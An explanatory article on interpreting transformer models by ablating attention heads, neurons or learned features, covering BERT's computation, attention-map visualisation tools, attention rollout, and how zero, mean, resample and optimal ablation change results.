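# Disabling attention heads or individual hidden features to interpret transformer models

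## What are attention heads and hidden features, and what does disabling one test?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the dominant architecture for language models. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a transformer without anyone choosing what each part should do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One of their basic tools is ablation, which means switching off one part of a trained model, running it on the same inputs and measuring how its behaviour changes. Neuroscience has an older version of this idea. Many early insights into brain regions came from the changes that followed damage to a particular area, as *An Overview of Computational Approaches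 for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recounts.

The disabled part may be an attention head, one of several parallel units that move information between tokens, or a much smaller unit called a hidden feature. Both are easiest to explain using a specific model, such as BERT-base, the smaller version of the Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*. It has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Studies that disable heads often use models of this size because it is still feasible to test every head, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

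### One sentence through BERT-base

BERT splits the sentence "The dog lost its ball" into five tokens, then adds a classification token at the front and a separator token at the end. Each of the seven tokens starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two possible input sentences it belongs to. The first layer therefore receives a table of seven rows and 768 columns, and every layer outputs a table of the same shape.

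A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Only the attention block moves information between tokens. It has 12 heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, the query, the key and the value. To update "its", a head takes the dot product of the query for "its" with the key of each of the seven tokens, divides the results by the square root of 64, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's result for "its" is the average of the seven value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

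$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad d_k=64.$$

The softmax part is a seven-by-seven table of weights called the attention map. If the row for "its" has most of its weight on "dog", the head's result for "its" consists mostly of whatever the value matrix extracts from "dog". The map records only which token a head moves information from. What information it moves is a separate matter, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

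Vaswani and colleagues combined the heads by laying their results end to end (12 times 64 is 768 again) and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum. Cut the output matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and each head contributes its own vector of 768 numbers, which the layer simply adds up. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write multi-head attention in this form and put a mask variable $\xi_h$ in front of each head:

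$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x},q)=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q),\qquad \xi_h\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of token vectors and $q$ is the vector of the token that the layer is updating. When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the equation describes the ordinary model. Setting $\xi_5$ to 0 removes the vector from head 5 and nothing else in that block. The other eleven heads compute their outputs in parallel from the same input, so those outputs don't change. No tensor shapes change either, and the model doesn't need retraining.

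The feed-forward block then treats each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this too as a sum, here with the constant terms left out:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{u=1}^{3072} n_u\,w^{\mathrm{out}}_u,\qquad n_u=g\!\left(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u\right).$$

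Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron. It is large when the token's vector lines up with the neuron's input weights, and the neuron adds $n_u$ times its output weights. A mask variable would work for neurons just as well as for heads.

The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the token's vector rather than overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the final vector for "its" is the starting vector plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Ablating a head removes one term from that sum. The effect on the model's answer can be disproportionate to the size of that term, because every later block computes a nonlinear function of the altered sum.

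Normalisation makes the picture less tidy, and more so in BERT than in recent models. LayerNorm takes a vector $z$, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Modern models normalise the input to each block, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and don't normalise the running sum. BERT, like the original transformer, normalises the sum after every addition. Because the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend on the whole vector, deleting one head from BERT also slightly rescales every other part's contribution. Treating BERT's computation as a running sum is therefore an approximation, but a usable one if $\sigma$ barely changes.

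### Filling gaps and predicting the next word

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly to fill in gaps. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask token, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. To adapt this general model to a particular task, they added a small output layer and continued training all the parameters on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A common task in ablation work is MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, so a result about a head in layer 8 strictly applies only to the copy that was tested.

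Generative models such as the GPT series predict the next token instead, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. A head in a GPT model therefore can't carry information from "ball" back to "its", as a head in BERT can. Researchers who ablate a part of BERT mostly report accuracy on the fine-tuned task, whereas with a generative model they can look directly at the probability of a particular next word.

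### The units smaller than a head

Three different things go by the name of hidden feature.

A hidden dimension is one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a token between layers. Unlike a head or a neuron, it is not a term in any of the sums above. Heads and neurons can write to all 768 coordinates, so zeroing one coordinate removes a small part of everything that passes through that point. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior, which is a reason to doubt that a single coordinate means much. However, their argument leaves out LayerNorm, and BERT's LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, so BERT's coordinates are not fully interchangeable.

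A neuron is one of the 3,072 units in the middle of a feed-forward block. The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so the rotation argument does not apply to neurons. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues consider individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. Many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

A learned feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers hope stands for one concept. They find it with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" by itself more broadly, to mean any structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

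| Unit | Where it sits | Number in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | attention block, 12 per layer | 144 |
| Hidden dimension | residual stream, 768 coordinates | 768, or 9,216 counted layer by layer |
| Neuron | feed-forward block, 3,072 per layer | 36,864 |
| Learned feature | a direction in the activations at a chosen point | no fixed number; whoever trains the autoencoder picks the dictionary size |

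An attention head also has far more weights than a neuron. Its four matrices hold 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, while a neuron has 1,536, with 768 incoming and 768 outgoing.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Michel and colleagues consider a head important if the score falls significantly without it, and "redundant given the rest of the model" if the score stays about the same. An ablation tests whether the rest of the model, without retraining, needs the missing part to do well on the inputs the researcher chose. For example, a head that handles quotation marks will look useless on a test set without quotations.

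A fall in the score is also ambiguous. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The model's activations on this prompt carry the information that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation that matters for any of these can stop the model from answering "Rome", so we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which information was lost. They suggest replacing the activation with one from a closely matched prompt, such as one about the Louvre, so that only one thing changes. This is one of several ways to disable a part of the model, and the choice can affect the result.

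Ablation mostly concerns necessity: does the behaviour suffer when the part is gone? Sufficiency is the converse matter of whether the part can produce the behaviour when everything else is switched off. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores for a set of parts $S$, averaged over the test inputs:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\text{score with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{score of the intact model}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{\text{score with all but } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{score of the intact model}}.$$

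If the score is plain accuracy, an ablation that reduces the model to guessing still gets a necessity below 1. BERT-base gets about 84% on MultiNLI and guessing among the three answers gets about 33%, so the necessity would be roughly 0.6. Removing any large enough set of components also does some damage, whatever they were for. Li and Subramani (2026) address this second problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by also ablating a random set with the same number and kinds of components. They count as necessity only the accuracy lost beyond the random ablation's loss, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

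A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Suppose two heads each copy "dog" to the position of "its", and later layers need only one of the copies. The heads form an OR gate, and removing them one at a time will show no effect because either is sufficient. If the later layers need both heads because each supplies half of what they use, the heads form an AND gate, and removing either one breaks the behaviour even though neither could produce it alone. Real models contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another head fails.

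A component's depth in the network also matters. In another of their toy examples, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to produce "Prize". Disrupting either one ruins the answer. If we instead run the model on random words and restore one component at a time to its value on the real prompt, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" but restoring the head does not. The neuron's restored value already reflects the head's output, so calling the neuron "sufficient" here cannot mean that it produces the answer without the head.

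The usual test of sufficiency for a learned feature is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations and checking whether the behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a steered model may skip the upstream computation that would normally have produced the feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats it as a standard error to conclude from either kind of result that one has found *the* mechanism, because a different set of parts might have worked equally well.

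### Pruning and probing

Pruning uses the same operation as ablation, but removes parts permanently to make a model smaller or faster. A mask variable alone saves no computation. When Michel and colleagues removed half the heads from BERT, the model processed up to 17.5% more examples per second on large batches, but gained almost no speed on single examples. For interpretation, the important difference from ablation is that engineers often train a pruned model further to recover lost performance. A good score after retraining shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but is no longer evidence about whether the original model relied on the missing heads.

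Probing leaves the model intact. A researcher records activations from some layer and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property from them, such as each word's part of speech. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but it does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) lists this among the method's main limitations in *Probing Classifiers*. He cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who arranged the training data so that a certain property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the model's activations.

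Some researchers combine the two methods. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, one first trains a probe and then deletes what it found. If $w$ is the direction along which the probe separates, say, nouns from other words, the edited activation is

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w,$$

and the measurement is how much worse the model does its own task with $\tilde h$ in place of $h$. This is an ablation of a direction. When $w$ points along a single coordinate axis, the formula zeroes one hidden dimension. It also inherits the weakness of other ablations: as Barez and colleagues warn, an unchanged score does not establish that the model ignored the information, since a second copy may survive elsewhere in the activations.

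## How are attention heads visualised, and what do the pictures show?

Most pictures of attention heads show the attention map. The table below is an invented map for four words of "The dog lost its ball", plus the separator token at the end. Each row is a token the head is updating, and each column is a token it reads from.

| | dog | lost | its | ball | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
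| **lost** | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **its** | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **ball** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| **separator** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Every row sums to 1, and the row for "its" has a weight of 0.80 on "dog". Columns have no fixed sum. The separator column adds up to 3.12 out of a possible 5, so 62% of the attention in this map goes to a token that isn't a word. The head may link possessives to their owners and do nothing elsewhere, but a head that links every pronoun to the first noun would produce the same map. Telling the two apart would require more sentences.

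Many tools draw the attention map as a grid of shaded cells, in which a few patterns recur. A vertical stripe means that nearly all tokens attend to the same one. In BERT this is often the separator token. In GPT-2 it is the first token, and *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) suggests that heads attend to it when the text lacks whatever they respond to. A diagonal means that each token attends to itself, or to its neighbour if the diagonal is offset by one cell. Blocks appear when BERT receives two sentences. Tokens attend to their own sentence in square blocks along the diagonal, and to the other sentence in blocks off it. In GPT models the half of the grid above the diagonal is empty, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's maps into five classes of this kind in 2019.

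### Drawing every head at once

BERT-base produces 144 attention maps for each input, and BERT-large produces 384. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that displays these maps in three ways.

The head view shows the sentence twice, in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines stand for larger weights, and the colour identifies the head. The model view shows every head's attention map as a thumbnail, in a grid with one row per layer and one column per head. Someone studying paraphrase detection, for example, can scan the grid for heads that connect the two sentences, whose thumbnails look cross-hatched, and click on one to enlarge it.

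The neuron view shows where a single attention weight comes from. "Neuron" here means one of the 64 coordinates of a query or key vector, not a unit in a feed-forward block. The score between two tokens is a sum of 64 products,

$$q\cdot k=\sum_{i=1}^{64}q_i k_i,$$

and the view displays the query, the key, the separate products, their sum and the final weight side by side. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades gradually with distance. The query vectors were nearly identical for all tokens except the first, so the wording of the text hardly affected this head. A few coordinates accounted for most of the fading. Vig suggested that editing them could lengthen or shorten the head's reach, but did not test this.

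### Do heads follow grammar?

Looking at pictures of attention can suggest what a head does, but checking this requires measuring its attention across many passages. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured every head of BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

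To test grammar, they used *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with grammatical relations between words. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier. For any word, the head's prediction is the other word with the largest attention weight, excluding special tokens. BERT splits about 8% of the words into pieces, so they first merged the pieces, summing the weights to a split word and averaging the weights from it. The baseline always picks the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using the best offset for each relation. Each arrow in the table points from the attending word to the correct prediction.

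| Relation | Example | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | the → dog | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | ball → lost | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | was → lost | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to noun | its → ball | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object | in → park | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
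| Noun modifier to noun | tennis → ball | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to verb | dog → lost | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Because the best of 144 heads is chosen for each relation, a 0.2-point lead over the baseline for noun modifiers could easily be chance, but a 47-point lead for direct objects is unlikely to be. No head works as a general parser, and for many relations even the best one barely improves on the baseline.

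Clark and colleagues also found a head, 5-4, that is somewhat like the invented one above. For words that refer back to something, it picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention scored 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%, and a simple rule-based system scored 69%.

They then trained a small classifier that combines the maps of all the heads, weighting each head according to the two words involved. It found the word that governs each word 77% of the time, which suggests that grammatical information is spread over many heads. As with any probe, the result does not show whether BERT uses that information.

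### The separator puzzle and the missing value vectors

The same study found that more than half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens. A passage of 128 tokens contains two of them, so an even spread would give them about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues think a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also computed how strongly BERT's error depends on each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the dependence is very small for weights on the separator, so small changes to those weights hardly affect the output. Another possible explanation is that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use. Separators should then attend widely, but they give over 90% of their attention to themselves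 and each other.

But a head's result is a weighted average, so how can a weight of 0.70 contribute next to nothing? The answer is in the part of the head that an attention map omits. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is what the value and output matrices make of token $j$. They propose plotting the length of each term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, in place of the weight alone. In the invented map, "lost" gives 0.70 to the separator and 0.15 to "dog". If $f$ turns the separator into a vector of length 1 and "dog" into one of length 8, the contributions are 0.70 and 1.20, and "dog" comes out ahead. Such differences do occur: in the most variable head of BERT-base, the lengths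 ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. After the correction, the separators' contribution was generally small, which supports the resting-place explanation. The correction also revealed that BERT gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length). The raw maps had hidden this because attention weights show almost no relation to word frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected weights matched source words to their translations more accurately than the raw weights.

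A vector's length is still only a rough guide to its effect. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, or later layers may not use what a long vector carries.

### Tracing attention through several layers

Maps from higher layers can also be misread, because their rows and columns are labelled with words, but each vector in those layers mixes information from many words. A large weight on "ball" in layer 8 does not necessarily mean that the head is using the word "ball".

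Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the average of all the heads' maps in layer $\ell$. Each token also keeps its old vector through the residual stream, so they count half of the new vector as coming from the token itself and multiply the layers together:

$$A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12 W^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}.$$

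Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the number of layers. The entry of $R$ for a final token and an input token is the sum of the weights of all routes between them, where each route's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. For example, if the map at the start of this section were the average for layer 1, and the attention weight from "ball" to "its" were 0.60 in layer 2, the route from "dog" via "its" to "ball" would contribute 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. A variant called attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow through the pipes.

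To test rollout and attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They ablated the input by replacing each word in turn with an unknown-word token, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared these changes with the attention of the classification token. For the raw weights, the average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers 2 to 6. For rollout it rose steadily to 0.71 in the last layer, and for attention flow it reached 0.70.

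The gain did not carry over to a second model, a compressed BERT fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The last layer's scores against a gradient-based measure of word importance were 0.09 with raw attention, 0.13 with rollout and 0.14 with flow. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) notes that rollout on images does not depend on which object the model is naming, so it may highlight two dogs when the prediction concerns one.

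Rollout also leaves out a lot: the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point to a further difficulty. Every $A^{(\ell)}$ is an averaging matrix, and multiplying averaging matrices can make the rows of the product more and more alike. They measure this by the largest difference between any two rows,

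$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j\lvert R_{ij}-R_{kj}\rvert,$$

which is 0 when all rows are identical. In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ shrank with depth. A rollout picture in which every token depends on the same few inputs may therefore owe much to the multiplication, and Biccari and colleagues do not take it as evidence that the model has learned anything.

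Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) also include the feed-forward blocks in *InTraVisTo*, a tool for visualising generative models. It works backwards from the output and splits the flow at each block according to vector lengths. If attention adds a vector $\delta$ to a residual stream $x$, attention's share of the flow is $\lVert\delta\rVert/(\lVert\delta\rVert+\lVert x\rVert)$. The tool draws the result as a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands stand for larger flows. A second drawing shows the vocabulary token that the vector at each layer and position most resembles.

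Brunello and colleagues asked the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse the number 13843234, and it swapped two digits. The second drawing showed that a feed-forward block near the top had produced the correct "8", but the residual stream still ended up at "3". When they inserted an "8" by hand, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra digit at the end. The flow diagram averages over heads, as rollout usually does, so it helps find a layer or position but not a particular head.

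### Looking at many sentences

An attention map shows what a head does in only one sentence, so Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) built *EXBERT* to compare it with the head's behaviour elsewhere. A user picks a token and one or more heads, and the tool searches an annotated corpus for the 50 tokens where those heads produced the most similar output. In "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", with "escape" masked, head 5-3 attends from the gap to the "to" before it. The closest matches in *The Wizard of Oz* were verbs, and they too attended mostly to an auxiliary word. Hoover and colleagues regard such results as hypotheses, because a few matches for one token may not represent the head's general behaviour. The tool can also hide special tokens and rescale the remaining weights, which makes fainter patterns visible.

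Other tools summarise each head with a score. *Dodrio* (2021) draws the heads as a grid of circles. Blue circles mark heads whose attention matches grammatical relations, scored using Clark and colleagues' method, and red circles mark heads that attend to words with strong sentiment or a large influence on the prediction. A circle's size shows the head's importance, which by default is its largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset. A head that sends all its attention to the separator could therefore score as very important. In a compressed version of BERT, nearly all heads scored close to 1, and the circles were all the same size.

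*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) colours each head by an importance score for the task. Users can click a cross on a head to remove it and see the updated prediction for the chosen example. This is an ablation, although it is labelled pruning in the tool. In a model that summarises news articles, researchers used the scores to decide which attention maps to read first. In several of the high-scoring heads, words attended to other occurrences of the same word, so that "photo" gave nearly all its attention to "photo" elsewhere in the article. Li and colleagues also demonstrated the tool to 20 language researchers. Many of the favourable comments were about the shaded grids, which work better for long documents than lines between words.

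AttentionViz, by Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), plots query and key vectors instead of an attention map. For each head, it takes the vectors of every token in 200 sentences, about 10,000 in all, and shows them as points in two or three dimensions. A query should lie close to the keys it attends to. Two adjustments make this possible without changing any attention weight. The first adds the same vector to all keys to move them closer to the queries. This changes every score for a given query by the same amount, which cancels out in the softmax. The second multiplies all queries by a constant and divides all keys by it. After these adjustments, the distance between a query and a key had an average rank correlation with their score of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2.

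The plotted heads have recognisable shapes. In layer 3 of BERT, several heads form spirals in which tokens later in the sentence sit closer to the centre, and in these heads each token attends to the next one. Small, tight clumps indicate that attention depends even more strictly on position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. Reducing 64 dimensions to two loses information, a concern that some researchers in Li and colleagues' group raised about similar plots.

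### Why a head attends where it does

Every picture so far leaves open which property of two tokens made their query and key match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using models from the AI company Anthropic. Before the softmax, a score depends separately on the residual stream at each of the two tokens. If a sparse autoencoder writes the attending token's vector as $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and the other token's vector as $\sum_j b_j u_j$, where the $u$ are learned features, the score splits into pairs:

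$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\left(u_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K u_j\right)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

The picture is a ranked list of these pairs, each with a description of the two features.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". An attention map can show that the last "Aunt" attends to "Sally". A list of the features behind that attention also shows why: "Sally" is a name, and specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model continued with generic aunt names instead. They intervened on roughly 3–10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

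The method explains attention scores, but the final weights also depend on how each token's score compares with the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other tokens, and for now researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an autoencoder. They studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that, given a list of items and a category, attend to the items in that category. For each query $q$ they collected keys $k_+$ from items in the category and keys $k_-$ from items outside it, and computed

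$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_+^{\top}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[q\,k_-^{\top}\right].$$

Whatever the two groups share cancels out. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main directions, then gives matching directions for queries and keys. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed just one pair of directions. Swapping a fruit's and an animal's components along these five directions shifted attention from one to the other far more than swapping them along five random directions. Some of the attention did not shift, so the head must use other features as well.

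In a second experiment, the prompts placed objects in boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and asked where one of them was. A head could find the box from the word "jam" or from the fact that the jam came second. Lee and colleagues drew three bars for each token: the part of its score due to the word, the part due to the order, and the part that neither explains. In their example, the head relied more on the word. The bars also showed scores that favoured wrong boxes, which the softmax would largely have hidden. However, the researcher has to decide beforehand which properties to look for.

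In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's newest tool, which combines several of these pictures, to examine heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. One head, known from earlier work to measure line width, turned out to do three unrelated things. It attends from one line break to the previous one, between the pieces of a long word, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its activations also form three separate clusters. When the researchers tried one year after another, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the feature lists had shown.

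Another head gives more attention to a place that does not belong with the others. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was in fact foreign, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. This pattern was hard to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

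## In what ways can a head or a feature be switched off, and does the choice change the result?

Switching off a head means replacing its output with something else. Michel and colleagues use a mask variable that replaces it with zeros. This is the easiest choice, but Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not necessarily a neutral one. Other replacements often do much less damage, and in at least one case using a different replacement changed the sign of a head's effect.

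### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on input $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines heads in reasoning models, splits this output into two parts:

$$a(x)=\mu+\delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over some reference dataset, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between its output on input $x$ and that average. The common methods differ in which part of the output they remove. The definitions below follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) and apply equally well to a neuron or a whole layer.

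| Method | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What remains of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | nothing |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | whatever its output has in common across the dataset |
| Resample ablation | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from the dataset | the average, plus a deviation that belongs to another input |
| Counterfactual ablation | $a(x^*)$, with $x^*$ matched to $x$ except for one detail | everything that does not depend on that detail |

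Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre in the prompt. Replacing an activation with the one from this changed prompt is a counterfactual ablation, though names vary, and Li and Subramani call this resample ablation too.

Suppose a head adds 5.2 to the logit of the right answer on one input, and 5.0 on average. (A logit is the raw score that the final softmax turns into a probability.) Ignoring effects through later layers, zero ablation lowers the logit by 5.2 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.2. The effect of resample ablation depends on which other input supplies the replacement output. If the head adds 4.1 on that input, the logit falls by 1.1, and if it adds 5.9, the logit rises by 0.7.

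Both 5.2 and 0.2 are correct, but they measure different things. The 5.2 is the head's total contribution, which matters to an engineer who wants to delete the head without replacing it. Someone who wants to know how the model picks "Rome" over "Paris" needs the 0.2, the part that depends on this particular input. The head adds the other 5.0 whatever the prompt is, so that part can't explain the choice, and a fixed constant could replace the head almost as well.

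The mean also depends on the dataset. If every prompt in it asks for the location of a landmark, the head's average output still contains whatever the head contributes to recognising such prompts, so mean ablation will not remove that contribution. The same head could look far more important if the mean were taken over ordinary web text.

### Why zeros can disrupt later layers

During training, a model's later layers adapt to what earlier heads normally produce. If a head usually adds 5.0, the later layers have probably never received an output of exactly zero from it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) warn in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that removing a head may shift the effective bias of later neurons and break them, even if the head had no meaningful role.

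For example, a neuron might output its total input when this is positive and 0 otherwise. One head always adds about 5 to that input, and training has given the neuron a bias of −5 to compensate. When the rest of the model supplies 0.8, the total is 0.8 + 5 − 5 = 0.8, so the neuron outputs 0.8. Zeroing the head makes the total −4.2, so the neuron outputs 0. It does the same on every input where the rest of the model supplies less than 5, so the model loses whatever the neuron was computing, although none of that information came from the head. Mean ablation would keep the head's contribution at about 5, so the neuron would still work.

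Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, from *spoofing*, the harm done by the replacement value itself. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another, or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. For example, if the prompt is about a dog and a resampled head supplies output from a sentence about a ship, later layers receive evidence for both, and their outputs may stop making sense.

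Replacing a head's output with its average can also produce a value that the head never outputs. For example, if one coordinate of the output is always close to either −3 or 3, its mean may be 0.

### Looking for a harmless constant

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. Let $M(X)$ be the intact model's prediction on input $X$, let $M(X;a)$ be its prediction with the chosen part fixed at $a$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure how far apart the two are. Optimal ablation replaces the part's output by

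$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big)\big].$$

There is no direct formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Nothing else in the model changes.

On average, zero, mean and resample ablation do at least as much damage as replacing the component's value with $a^*$, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Each uses a replacement that is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is either the loss at one constant or an average of the losses at several, and neither can be lower than the loss at $a^*$. All these methods delete the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

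They measured the difference for attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. Their reference was counterfactual ablation with the names swapped for random others, since a closely matched prompt should cause little spoofing.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
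|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

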